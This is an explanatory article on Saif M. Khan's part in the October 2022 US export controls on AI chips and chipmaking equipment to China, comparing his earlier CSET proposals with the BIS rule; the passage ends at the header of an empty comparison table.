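# Saif M. Khan and the October 2022 US Chip Export Controls

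## What is publicly known about Khan's work at the National Security Council

Saif M. Khan is a technology policy specialist who has written since 2019 about limiting China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. Under President Biden, he was a Director for Technology and National Security at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy across departments. The post covered semiconductors, artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum information technology. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department imposed controls on exports of high-end AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, and it tightened the controls in October 2023.

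Reporters describe Khan as one of the officials who turned ideas from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, into the October 2022 controls. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that he "helped design" them. No more direct attribution is publicly known, and no known official document, interview or news account credits him with a specific provision.

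### Licences, rules and who writes them

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country, or for a given use. A US "ban" on selling a chip to China usually means that the seller needs a licence and is unlikely to get one. The 2022 controls came with a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse an application unless the applicant shows good reason for an exception.

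The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The NSC cannot issue export rules. Its staff bring the interested departments together, try to get them to agree, and take unresolved disagreements to the national security adviser and the president. Authorship is hard to trace because an idea may start with an NSC director, change in meetings with four or five departments, and be published in a BIS document that names none of the people who worked on it.

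A few technical terms recur in the rules. Chipmaking equipment means the machines a chip factory needs, such as lithography tools, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and tools that etch, deposit and inspect layers of material. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced processes. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

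The foreign direct product rule became prominent because an earlier restriction failed. In 2019 the first Trump administration put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist whose members can receive US technology only under licence. Suppliers got around this by arguing that their goods were not US exports because they had not been shipped from the United States, according to Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, who spoke to The Wire China. In 2020 the administration responded with the foreign direct product rule, which let it stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from selling chips to Huawei even though the chips were made abroad and never crossed US territory.

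### Career and missing dates

Khan studied physics at Wayne State University and law at Ohio State. According to his CSET biography, he then spent a decade as an intellectual property lawyer, at the firm Brinks Gilson & Lione and at technology companies including Hewlett-Packard, where he supported software businesses with machine learning portfolios. He had joined CSET as a research fellow by December 2019, the date of the earliest memo on his CSET publications list. He wrote about AI chips, the semiconductor supply chain and export controls, and testified on the subject before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

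While at the NSC, Khan also held a university appointment. The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) introduces him as a Visiting Professor of the Practice who "has also been serving as" an NSC director. Universities can lend staff to the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and one of Khan's CSET colleagues joined the White House that way. Khan's two titles would fit such an arrangement, but neither ARLIS nor any other employer has described his position that way.

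The fullest list of Khan's jobs is *Saif Khan*, a profile from the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank where he is now a Distinguished Technology Fellow. It adds that he was Senior Advisor to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and Counselor for Critical and Emerging Technologies to the Secretary of Commerce, where he was also the Secretary's principal adviser and coordinator on AI policy. The Commerce Department's *Saif Khan; Senior Advisor to the Secretary for Critical and Emerging Technologies* gives a slightly different title, possibly for an earlier stage of the same job. *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, by jacobkdavis (2025), a critic of the export controls, reports that Khan moved again in January 2025, becoming Senior Advisor to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, the official who runs BIS. No other source reports this move, and Khan's own profile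 omits it. He had begun publishing with IFP by October 2025.

None of these biographies gives dates for Khan's NSC post. The Wire China places him in the administration by 2021, along with other CSET alumni who took jobs at the NSC and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. His departure is harder to date. The House created the Select Committee in January 2023, so if Khan went from the White House to the committee and then to Commerce, which is the most likely order, he left the NSC in 2023 or later. But IFP lists the jobs without years, and the order is a guess.

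The record does not show whether Khan was still at the NSC when BIS tightened the controls in October 2023. He may have been there, on Capitol Hill, or already at Commerce. Where he worked matters a lot to anyone trying to connect him with the second round of rules, because by then the White House and Commerce were arguing about where to set the limits.

### How the policy came about

According to The Wire China, work on the controls began during the transition, before Biden took office, when the incoming team received instructions to start on chipmaking equipment. It names Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra, Khan and Jason Matheny, all from CSET, and Chris McGuire, who had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that Congress created. With the backing of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, the group turned its ideas into a plan to limit the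 flow of chipmaking tools to China.

Controls on tools limit what China can manufacture, but they don't stop Chinese companies from buying chips from the American designer Nvidia. The officials therefore extended the plan to cover AI chips themselves, and used the foreign direct product rule to prevent firms in third countries from supplying them instead. It is not publicly known who proposed the extension. The group members' earlier writing does not show who it was, because Khan and some of his colleagues had written about both tools and chips.

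According to a 2026 Carnegie Endowment history of Biden's China policy, based partly on interviews with officials, the NSC's technology directorate, which included Khan's post, had set out its approach in an internal strategy paper by the summer of 2021. The Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that meets under the national security adviser, had also approved the paper by then. A first plan was ready late that year, and months of argument followed. The Wire China reports that Biden had signed off by early 2022, but according to Carnegie, industry lobbying and debate between departments delayed a final decision beyond that. Both accounts could be right if Biden approved the policy in principle and left its scope undecided, though neither describes it that way.

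Events in the summer of 2022 determined the timing of the controls. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and talks with Japan and the Netherlands, the other main makers of chipmaking equipment, were going slowly. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan on August 2, and China responded with large military exercises around the island. Former officials say the exercises made it easier to impose the controls but did not cause them. On August 26 the government privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China. The government issued the full rule six weeks later.

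Officials had more than one reason for wanting the controls. The Pentagon worried that the Chinese military was catching up. The NSC team assumed that AI capability rises steeply with computing power, so a small restriction early on would have large effects later. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Biden officials saw the restrictions as essential to winning a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In public, officials put more weight on weapons in 2022. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a September 2025 interview, Chhabra recalled that the development of language models had been "a big focus" in 2022, but that the use of chips for nuclear modelling and weapons design was easier for people to understand. Chhabra added that this use was real, but not on a scale that export controls would much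 affect.

Buchanan was more guarded when Allen asked him the same question in a public interview, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). He had believed in the importance of computing power since before entering government, but he declined to say what colleagues were thinking in 2022, and said China's military use of American chips was reason enough for the controls. Khan's own reasons at the time are not on record. His earlier think tank papers give some idea of them, but an official may argue on quite different grounds inside government.

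The departments agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how far to go. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Energy wanted stricter controls than Commerce, the US Trade Representative and, most vocally, the Treasury. Treasury officials doubted that the United States could slow China down for long. They preferred to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology to give Washington bargaining power, and they expected a cut-off to push Beijing into building its own industry. The NSC replied that Xi Jinping's government was already trying to replace American suppliers as fast as it could, so the dependence would not last, and that the chips would help the Chinese military in the meantime. Biden sided with the NSC.

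The argument resumed in 2023. Nvidia had responded to the first rule by designing the A800, a modified chip for the Chinese market that fell just outside the limits. One person familiar with the talks told The Wire China that the Commerce Department, which writes the rules, proposed letting Nvidia keep selling something "basically equivalent" to the A800, and that the White House and the three other departments refused. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo did support other parts of the 2023 tightening, including its wider geographic reach. No account of either dispute reports what Khan said or whether he was present.

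### The other officials

Khan was one of several people who could be credited with this policy, and most of the others outranked him. In October 2022, *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose 2022) called Sullivan "an architect" of the controls. Sullivan both backed the controls and supplied the doctrine behind them. Three weeks before the rule came out, he said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as it could.

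Among officials below Sullivan, former officials most often mention Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. Several told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect who got Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate. A former Commerce official recalled that Chhabra had a clear purpose from the first day and that Chhabra's team stretched the existing law "as far as it could go." Matheny ranked higher than Chhabra. CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles* lists Matheny's titles as deputy assistant to the president, NSC coordinator for technology and national security, and deputy director for national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. But Matheny left the White House in June 2022, four months before the rule.

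McGuire was deputy senior director in the same directorate from 2022 to 2024, according to CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*. The Carnegie Endowment credits McGuire and Chhabra, working with the NSC's international economics team, with leading the search for chokepoints in the chip supply chain and for the legal tools to exploit them. Chokepoints are inputs that advanced chip production requires and only a few countries supply. Khan had published at length on this subject, so it is a little surprising that the passage doesn't mention him. He may have had a smaller part in the work than his papers would suggest, or the omission may only reflect that histories based on interviews tend to focus on senior people and those who were interviewed.

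Buchanan, who held the same title as Khan, is the closest comparison. Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions, and no outlet of similar standing has used such a phrase for Khan alone. Asked at CSIS how the October 2022 decision came about, Buchanan spoke of a group that included Chhabra, McGuire "and the like", and gave Sullivan and Biden much of the credit for hearing out "a bunch of tech folks". He did not mention Khan in that answer. A little later, he left the equipment side of the policy to "other experts". He may have meant Khan, who was such an expert, but BIS and the Pentagon also had people who knew the equipment.

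Another NSC official, Thomas Krueger, had a job devoted entirely to export controls. He was Director of Strategic Trade and Nonproliferation from 2020 to 2022. According to Just Security's *Thomas Krueger*, he advised the president and the national security adviser on export controls and coordinated the departments' positions on them, including on AI and semiconductor equipment. He left for a law firm in June 2022, when the plan had existed for months. On paper, at least, Krueger was responsible for some of the coordination that one might attribute to Khan during most of the period in which the policy took shape.

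BIS had to produce a rule that companies could follow and officials could enforce. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge, defended going ahead before allies had signed up. Later, in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, he justified the controls by citing AI's future role in military operations. Thea Kendler, who served under Estevez as assistant secretary for export administration, described choosing the technical limits as "a fraught process" in which the information kept changing. The more that process shaped the final text, the less of it anyone can attribute to Khan, an NSC director, based on an earlier paper.

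### The Open Philanthropy criticism

Some critics think the group's shared background matters most. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the think tank's funding. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future and hence to the dangers of advanced AI.

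In May 2023 the socialist magazine Jacobin published *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, which called longtermists "key players" in the October 2022 decision. The same writer went further in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), which said the controls gave "every indication" of careful direction by CSET. It said CSET alumni held White House posts from which they could dictate the contents, and had already written at length about using export rules to hold back Chinese AI. This argument relies on the officials' backgrounds and the resemblance between their earlier writing and the controls. It shows that they wanted such a policy and were in a position to press for it, which they do not dispute, but not that the think tank, still less its donor, steered them once they were in government. Khan appears by name in the writer's third piece, where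 jacobkdavis calls him "the leading spokesman for the semiconductor embargo", which describes his advocacy more than anything he did at the NSC.

Buchanan's case is better documented. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records released under the Freedom of Information Act to show that Matheny brought Buchanan in from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Moskovitz was a major early investor in the AI company Anthropic, which later urged the second Trump administration to keep chip controls in place. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had complained that such hires let AI companies shape policy from the inside. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White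 House staff, and pointed out that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. The newspaper acknowledges that donors often back people who already agree with them.

A further and probably stronger reply is that the US government was already moving toward such controls before anyone from CSET worked in the Biden White House. The AI commission recommended export controls on China in its 2021 report to Congress. By then, the first Trump administration had used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei, put China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, on the Entity List, and pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China its most advanced machines. This reply has limits, though, because Trump's measures fell mostly on named companies, while the 2022 controls applied to China as a whole, which was the step the CSET group had argued for. The commission was also not entirely separate from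 CSET, since Matheny was a commission member.

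## What Khan proposed before joining the government

At CSET, Khan argued for countrywide controls on China, but mainly on chipmaking machines. He wanted most sales of finished chips to continue. He reasoned that if China could not make advanced chips, it would have to keep buying them from democracies, which could then refuse to sell to the Chinese military and other buyers they considered dangerous. He developed the idea in papers published between December 2019 and January 2021, and presented it to the Senate in March 2021.

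### The dependence argument

In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019), Khan identified lithography tools as a key constraint on China's ability to make chips at 45 nm and below. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential models, so he proposed coordinated export controls. CSET's summary of the memo lists deposition, etching and process control tools, mostly from American and Japanese companies, as secondary chokepoints.

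Khan made a fuller case in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, an April 2020 Brookings Institution paper written with Carrick Flynn, a CSET colleague (Khan and Flynn 2020). A state-of-the-art chip factory cost more than $10 billion, and each new generation had forced some companies to drop out. In 2019, 94 chipmakers had or planned capacity at 180 nm or below, but only three (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) had or planned it at 5 nm. Khan and Flynn argued that, with room for so few companies, a heavily subsidised Chinese industry would grow at the expense of American, Taiwanese and South Korean factories. It would also let China make its own chips for weapons and surveillance.

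They saw a weakness in how Beijing subsidized its chip industry. Of an initial $12.7 billion from a state chip fund, about $8.3 billion went to factories, which needed foreign machines, and only $1 billion went to equipment and materials. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan held over 90% of the world equipment market, and China produced about 2% of the world's equipment. If the three countries stopped selling to China, the subsidies would buy very little.

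Khan and Flynn's highest priority was lithography equipment that could make chips at 45 nm and below. Governments already controlled some of it but usually granted the licences, and the rules did not cover argon fluoride immersion machines, which chipmakers used for chips as advanced as 7 nm. Khan (2020) explained in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* that the American rule covered machines with a "minimum resolvable feature size" of 45 nm or less, which it defined as the wavelength of the light, times 0.35, divided by the numerical aperture (a property of the lens that affects how fine a pattern it can print). The best argon fluoride immersion machines use 193 nm light and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nm. The rule did cover extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes and which chipmakers need for mass production at 5 nm.

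Khan and Flynn estimated that losing all capacity at 45 nm and below would cut Chinese companies' share of world chip capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%. Adjusted for quality, their share would fall from 3% to 0.2%. The adjustment counts transistors instead of wafers (the silicon discs that factories turn into chips), because a more advanced factory fits more transistors on each wafer.

These figures describe a severe scenario with no date. It assumes that Chinese companies could not keep their imported machines running once foreign suppliers stopped repairing them. As evidence, Khan and Flynn pointed to Fujian Jinhua, a memory chipmaker that the United States cut off in 2018. American and Dutch equipment companies withdrew their staff, and Jinhua's new $6 billion factory stopped work. But Jinhua was still installing the factory's equipment, so the case is weaker evidence about factories that already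 run well.

The near-total collapse in quality-adjusted capacity also depends on leaving out foreign-owned factories in China. When Khan and Flynn counted those factories and assumed that governments would exempt them, China's share fell from 22.6% to 18.0%, or from 6.1% to 3.3% adjusted for quality.

### Three goals and eight options

Among Khan's papers, the January 2021 brief *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* is the closest to a plan for government. It set out eight options under three goals, and explained which to try first and what to do if those failed (Khan, 2021).

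Goal 1 was to slow the building of chip factories in China. The simplest way was to control lithography alone (option 1A). Lithography tools are specific to particular nodes, so officials could set a precise limit. A factory without the right lithography tool also has no use for the rest of the production line. The United States would need cooperation from only Japan and the Netherlands.

If the Dutch refused, the United States and Japan could lead controls on other machines, such as atomic layer etching tools, ion implanters and inspection equipment (option 1B). Khan thought these controls might not last as long, because China had better prospects of making such machines itself. If every producer agreed, they could control both groups of machines (option 1C). The United States would then give up sales of its own, which might persuade the Dutch and Japanese to do the same. China would also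 have to replace many kinds of equipment at once, instead of putting all its subsidies into lithography.

Option 2 added materials, specifically photomasks, which carry a chip's pattern, and photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that receive it. Factories use up photoresist as they make chips, so losing the supply would hurt existing factories quickly. Option 3 concerned electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to design chips. American companies had 96% of the EDA market. Before anyone can design a chip for a factory, an EDA company has to adapt its software to that factory's process, using the factory's data. Khan wanted to stop American companies from doing this for advanced Chinese factories. He conceded that export controls might not be enough, because information might flow only from the Chinese factory to the American company.

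Goal 2, slowing China's chip designers, was a fallback in case China's chip factories kept advancing. The United States could deny the designers EDA software and licensed chip designs (option 4). Khan was wary of this because people can pirate EDA software and the controls could cost American companies revenue. He saw less risk in keeping leading foreign factories' process data from Chinese EDA developers (option 5), since those factories did little business with the Chinese developers.

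Goal 3 was to control China's access to finished chips, and it applied only if one of the other two goals had succeeded. Otherwise, Chinese buyers could switch to Chinese suppliers. Khan and Flynn had already warned that chip controls might be inadvisable until equipment controls had limited China's capacity. The government imposed chip and equipment controls together in October 2022.

Khan listed several legal routes to this goal. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea could control what their own chipmakers exported (option 6A), or the United States could use the foreign direct product rule (option 6B). It could also amend the de minimis rule, which covers foreign goods with enough controlled American content, to count chip designs as content (option 6C). If China had advanced factories but weak designers, governments would also need to block the transfer of chip designs to China for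 manufacture (option 7). Option 8 extended the controls to cloud computing.

### Where to set the limit

Khan compared four thresholds for equipment controls. Each would cover equipment for making chips at the stated node or below. China could still make older chips, but they cost more to make and run for the same computing power.

| Threshold | Cost of chips just outside it, compared with 5 nm chips | Chinese equipment market affected in 2021 | Gross margin lost by equipment makers | Khan's assessment |
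|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion | $8.2 billion | Moderately effective in the near term |
| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion | $6.3 billion | Highly effective in at least the near term |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion | $920 million | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm | Less than twice | None | Minimal | Highly effective in the long term, but perhaps too limited |

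American, Japanese and Dutch companies stood to earn about $12.5 billion in revenue from China in 2021, at a gross margin (revenue minus the cost of making the goods) of 45%. Khan assumed that sales would stay depressed for two years, so a complete cut-off would cost the companies about $11.2 billion in gross margin. He then scaled that figure down for each threshold. He proposed that governments give the companies the same amount in research funding, partly to win over the allies.

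A 45 nm limit would hold China back the most, but it would cost the most, and SMIC already had plenty of capacity at that level. China was trying to develop its own 28 nm tools, though Khan thought it might struggle in the near term. It was making no comprehensive effort at 16 nm, so controls at that level would probably stay effective longer, at about a ninth of the cost of a 45 nm limit. A 5 nm limit would cost almost nothing but leave China free to build factories for chips nearly as good as the best.

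Khan called 45 nm the boldest choice but thought 28 or 16 nm "more sustainably effective", whereas the April 2020 paper had recommended 45 nm without offering alternatives. He had also become less sure that existing factories would wear out. He now expected China's advanced capacity to freeze or perhaps shrink, and said it was more speculative that imported machines would go unrepaired. The projected fall to 10.6% of world capacity comes from the earlier proposal.

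### The conditions

Khan thought equipment controls would work only if officials applied a presumption of denial to sales to Chinese factories, and he wanted Congress to check that they did. When officials judged applications case by case, they usually approved them. Khan found that exporters filed only seven applications to send chipmaking equipment to China in 2018, and officials approved all seven. There were so few partly because the government had stopped controlling some equipment, including an important type of etching tool in 2016. American equipment exports to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019.

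Khan suggested that policymakers could, "under appropriate conditions", exempt factories in China owned by American or allied companies if the factories obeyed the controls on chips. He was firmer about new foreign-owned factories, which he said should face restrictions.

He also wanted governments to apply a control only if all the producing countries adopted it together and China could not make the item itself. The existing forum for agreeing on export controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had 42 members, including Russia, and Khan expected it to be slow. He proposed a new group of chip-producing countries: the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom.

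Two earlier failures of US export controls supported these tests. When the United States restricted satellite exports on its own, foreign manufacturers took the business. Khan concluded that a 2015 US ban on supplying Intel processors to several Chinese supercomputing centres had backfired. The centres switched to Chinese-designed chips, and their Sunway TaihuLight was the world's most powerful supercomputer from 2016 to 2018.

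The foreign direct product rule let the United States act without its allies' agreement. It had worked against Huawei, and Khan thought every advanced factory would need American equipment for the foreseeable future. Even so, he wanted officials to use it "narrowly and judiciously", for major security risks and only when cooperation failed. The rule was hard to enforce and an imposition on allies, and using it too freely could encourage foreign companies to remove American technology from their products. He also thought the threat of using it might help persuade allies to agree.

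Khan also suggested that if China ended its chip subsidies, the United States and its allies could drop the stricter controls and keep only those on a few core technologies, such as lithography, at 16 nm and below. So he treated some of the equipment controls as a way to change Chinese industrial policy, though he opposed using controls for purely economic ends.

### Why he wanted civilian chip sales to continue

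Khan expected equipment makers to recover from export controls because world demand for chips would stay about the same, and any factories not built in China would be built elsewhere with the same machines. He did not expect chip companies to recover in this way, because their lost customers would still be in China. Nvidia earned 24% of its revenue there and Intel 27%. He warned that broad chip controls could "severely and irreparably harm the U.S. semiconductor industry".

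The sales also helped to pay for the American lead in technology. In 2019, the American chip industry spent $39.8 billion on research and development, while the government spent $1.7 billion on chip-specific research. A ban would also help Chinese chipmakers, because their customers would have to look for local suppliers. Khan estimated private Chinese spending on American and allied chips at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, compared with $15 billion in annual state subsidies. His notes include much lower estimates. One of them, which counts only chips that China uses at home instead of re-exporting inside other products, is under $100 billion but still several times the size of the subsidies.

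Khan proposed refusing chips to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human rights violators and anyone working with the military, and broadly allowing other sales. This would have left most of the market open. The US Defense Department uses less than 1% of the world's chips, and he doubted that the Chinese military used much more.

The small size of military demand is also the main difficulty with his proposal. Officials would have to find a few dangerous purchases among very many ordinary ones, and China's government encourages private companies to support the military. A general ban is easier to enforce because officials don't have to establish what each buyer intends, but Khan judged that it would cost American industry too much. For AI chips, he proposed first finding out who was buying them.

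### AI chips and cloud computing

In October 2020, American controls on China did not cover graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that companies most often use to train AI models. In a separate box in the January 2021 brief, Khan proposed that governments monitor sales of AI chips to "countries of concern" and restrict them if necessary. Sellers would need to report only quarterly on who bought the chips, which types and how many, including resales within those countries.

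Governments could then cut off particular users. Khan meant users who developed AI for military purposes, or who developed it so unsafely or unethically that rivals might feel pressure to neglect safety too. One of his examples was a foreign government using AI on a large scale to find security flaws for cyberattacks on the United States and its allies.

He limited the scheme to chips that could train the most advanced systems at a reasonable cost. These included leading-edge server versions of GPUs, reprogrammable chips called FPGAs, and specialised AI training chips. One possible test was a performance threshold that only server chips could meet. He saw no need to control smartphone chips or general-purpose processors. He called the foreign direct product rule the "simplest and most powerful" tool for this scheme. He described the rule less favourably elsewhere, but the two positions are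 compatible because most buyers under this scheme would only have had their purchases reported.

Cloud computing could undermine any of these controls. A Chinese organisation could set up a shell company in the United States and rent computing power from an American provider without importing any chips. Under option 8, providers would have to check the identity and plans of customers who made very large purchases. Providers might also need a licence to serve customers who would have needed one to import the chips. Khan wanted other countries with large cloud industries to join in. He did not know which law would be best to use, as existing export controls did not cover such purchases.

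### His forecasts and Senate testimony

Khan predicted in the 2019 memo that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years. He cited its shortage of skilled workers, the extreme complexity of the technology, and the monopolistic advantages of existing companies. In January 2021, he wrote that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV machines and might never succeed, though he added that "a surprise is possible."

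Khan thought China might retaliate by restricting rare earths or gallium, a metal that some specialised chips require. He considered the gallium risk moderate because most chips use silicon and other countries could produce more of the metal. China could also penalise foreign companies, but he thought drastic action unlikely because it would drive supply chains out of the country.

Two months later, Khan (2021) made less specific recommendations in *Testimony before the United States Senate Committee on Foreign Relations*. He called for tighter multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment and generous funding for American chip factories. He wanted tight controls on technology exports to human rights abusers, such as Chinese companies that used AI for surveillance, but did not propose general controls on chips. He also recommended looking for ways to work with China on AI safety, to build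 confidence and "avoid races to the bottom."

Khan's answers to senators in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China* (2021) were consistent with the January brief. He asked for more multilateral and more targeted export controls, and described $37 billion for domestic chipmaking as an "initial down payment". When the committee's senior Republican, James Risch, raised the risk of spying by Chinese students, Khan replied that very few of them were a concern and that the United States gained from their work. Risch said intelligence officials were far more worried. Mitt Romney, another Republican senator, asked how the United States could match China's long-term strategy. Khan answered that China still depended on the United States and its allies for some advanced technologies, including semiconductors, and that American policy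 should try to preserve this leverage while it lasted.

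## The October 7, 2022 rule compared with Khan's proposals

Nineteen months after Khan testified to the Senate, BIS restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines and services that factories need to make advanced chips. The factory controls were close to what Khan had proposed in January 2021, including a limit near 16 nm. The chip controls were much broader than his, applying to civilian buyers as well as the military. BIS imposed both sets of controls before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to match them.

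The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on October 13. BIS cited an "urgent need" to counter China's actions and issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. According to a BIS press release, the equipment controls took effect on October 7, the limits on help from Americans on October 12, and the chip and supercomputer controls on October 21.

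### Stated reasons and the September letters

BIS gave military modernization and human rights as its reasons for the rule. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous military systems and design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and was using AI to track its citizens. Khan had named much the same uses, but BIS did not adopt his industrial argument about subsidised Chinese factories. Three weeks after the rule, Estevez said the measures were "purely about national security" at a Washington think tank event, CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022).

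In his speech on September 16, Sullivan had described a wider aim of maintaining "as large of a lead as possible" in some key technologies, including advanced chips. A fixed limit suits that aim because the gap grows as factories elsewhere move to newer nodes. Khan's proposed limits were also fixed, but he had chosen among them partly by how much they would cost equipment makers.

The first restrictions were in place before Sullivan spoke. BIS can impose a licence requirement by writing to a company, without publishing a rule, and it had done this to Nvidia and its American rival AMD. The letters became public on September 1. AMD said it could no longer sell its MI250 chip to China but believed the MI100 was unaffected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*. Nvidia stood to lose $400 million in one quarter. The October rule replaced the letters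 with limits that applied to every seller.

### Why the A100 needed a licence and the A800 did not

BIS created a new category, 3A090, for chips that can exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips and have a processing score of at least 4,800. The data rate counts both directions but excludes data exchanged with memory chips that lose their contents without power. The processing score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

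Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 gives 624 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 312 trillion at 16 bits:

624 × 8 = 4,992

312 × 16 = 4,992

The data sheet also gives figures twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but the A100 exceeds 4,800 with either set of figures. NVLink, the connection between Nvidia's chips, runs at 600 gigabytes a second on the A100, so the chip met both conditions. It was only 4% over the processing limit by the lower figure, and NVLink alone put it exactly at the transfer limit, so officials probably chose the limits with this chip in mind.

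Nvidia confirmed on November 7 that it was offering the A800 in China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). Lenovo Press' product guide, *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, lists the same 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second as the A100, so the A800 also scored 4,992. But its NVLink ran at 400 gigabytes a second, which Lenovo Press describes as the only difference from the A100. Nvidia gives the same speed for a later workstation version. Adding 64 gigabytes a second from the standard PCIe connection brings the total to 464, below the threshold of 600. A chip had to meet both conditions to fall into the new category, so the A800 was outside it.

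CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that the White House intended the transfer limit to restrict chips that data centres link together to train large AI models, without restricting powerful chips for single machines such as game consoles. The A800 was a data centre chip with all of the A100's processing power, so the limit separated the two groups poorly. BIS closed the gap a year later.

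### Chips made abroad and supercomputers

BIS wrote three versions of the foreign direct product rule to cover chips made abroad. One applies to chips in the new category, and computers containing them, if they were made with certain American technology or software, or in a factory that depends on American equipment. Estevez gave the example of a Chinese company that designs an advanced chip and has TSMC make it. TSMC could no longer send the chip to China without a licence.

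Another version of the restriction applies to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the National University of Defense Technology and the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. CSIS concluded that these organisations could no longer have any type of chip made abroad, not just the best AI chips.

The third version corresponds to the rule's control on supercomputers. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that could theoretically perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). Sellers also needed a licence for many less powerful chips if they knew the chips were going into such a machine in China. An A800 can perform up to 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so about 5,100 of them in that space would have met the definition. Nvidia could sell the chip freely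 to most Chinese customers, but probably not to someone it knew was building a machine on that scale.

### Factories, machines and American staff

The factory controls depended mainly on where an item was going. Exporters needed a licence to send any item under US export jurisdiction, however ordinary, if they knew it would help develop or produce chips at a factory in China that made any of the following:

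- logic chips, which do calculations, at 16 or 14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat
- NAND chips, which store data, with 128 layers or more
- DRAM chips, which serve as working memory, at a half-pitch (a measure of how closely the features are packed) of 18 nm or less

An exporter who did not know what a factory made still needed a licence for chipmaking equipment and for related materials, software and technology. BIS created a category for certain machines, including some that deposit tungsten or cobalt in very narrow gaps, and required a licence to send them anywhere in China. Estevez said there were "11 or so" of these machines and that only American companies made them. BIS also controlled parts for Chinese companies trying to build their own chipmaking equipment.

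The controls on "US persons" (American citizens, permanent residents, companies and anyone in the United States) went further. An existing law let BIS restrict Americans from supporting foreign weapons programmes, but usually only when they knew they were doing so. BIS argued that China's policy of joining civilian and military industry made it too hard to tell where a chip would end up. It therefore required Americans to get a licence to ship or service equipment for advanced Chinese factories, even if the equipment was entirely foreign. Estevez admitted that this surprised many people, and he did not know how many Americans had left their jobs. He said he wanted to reach people who made decisions or worked on the production lines, and "was not trying to go after the billing clerk".

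BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for Chinese-owned factories. It said it would judge applications case by case for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or listed partner countries, which include South Korea and Taiwan, considering the technology, the customers and the owner's compliance plans. This exception applied only to chipmaking. For AI chips, an American company with a data centre in China faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese company.

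### Khan's proposals beside the rule

| Subject | Khan's proposals, 2020–2021 | October 2022 rule | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
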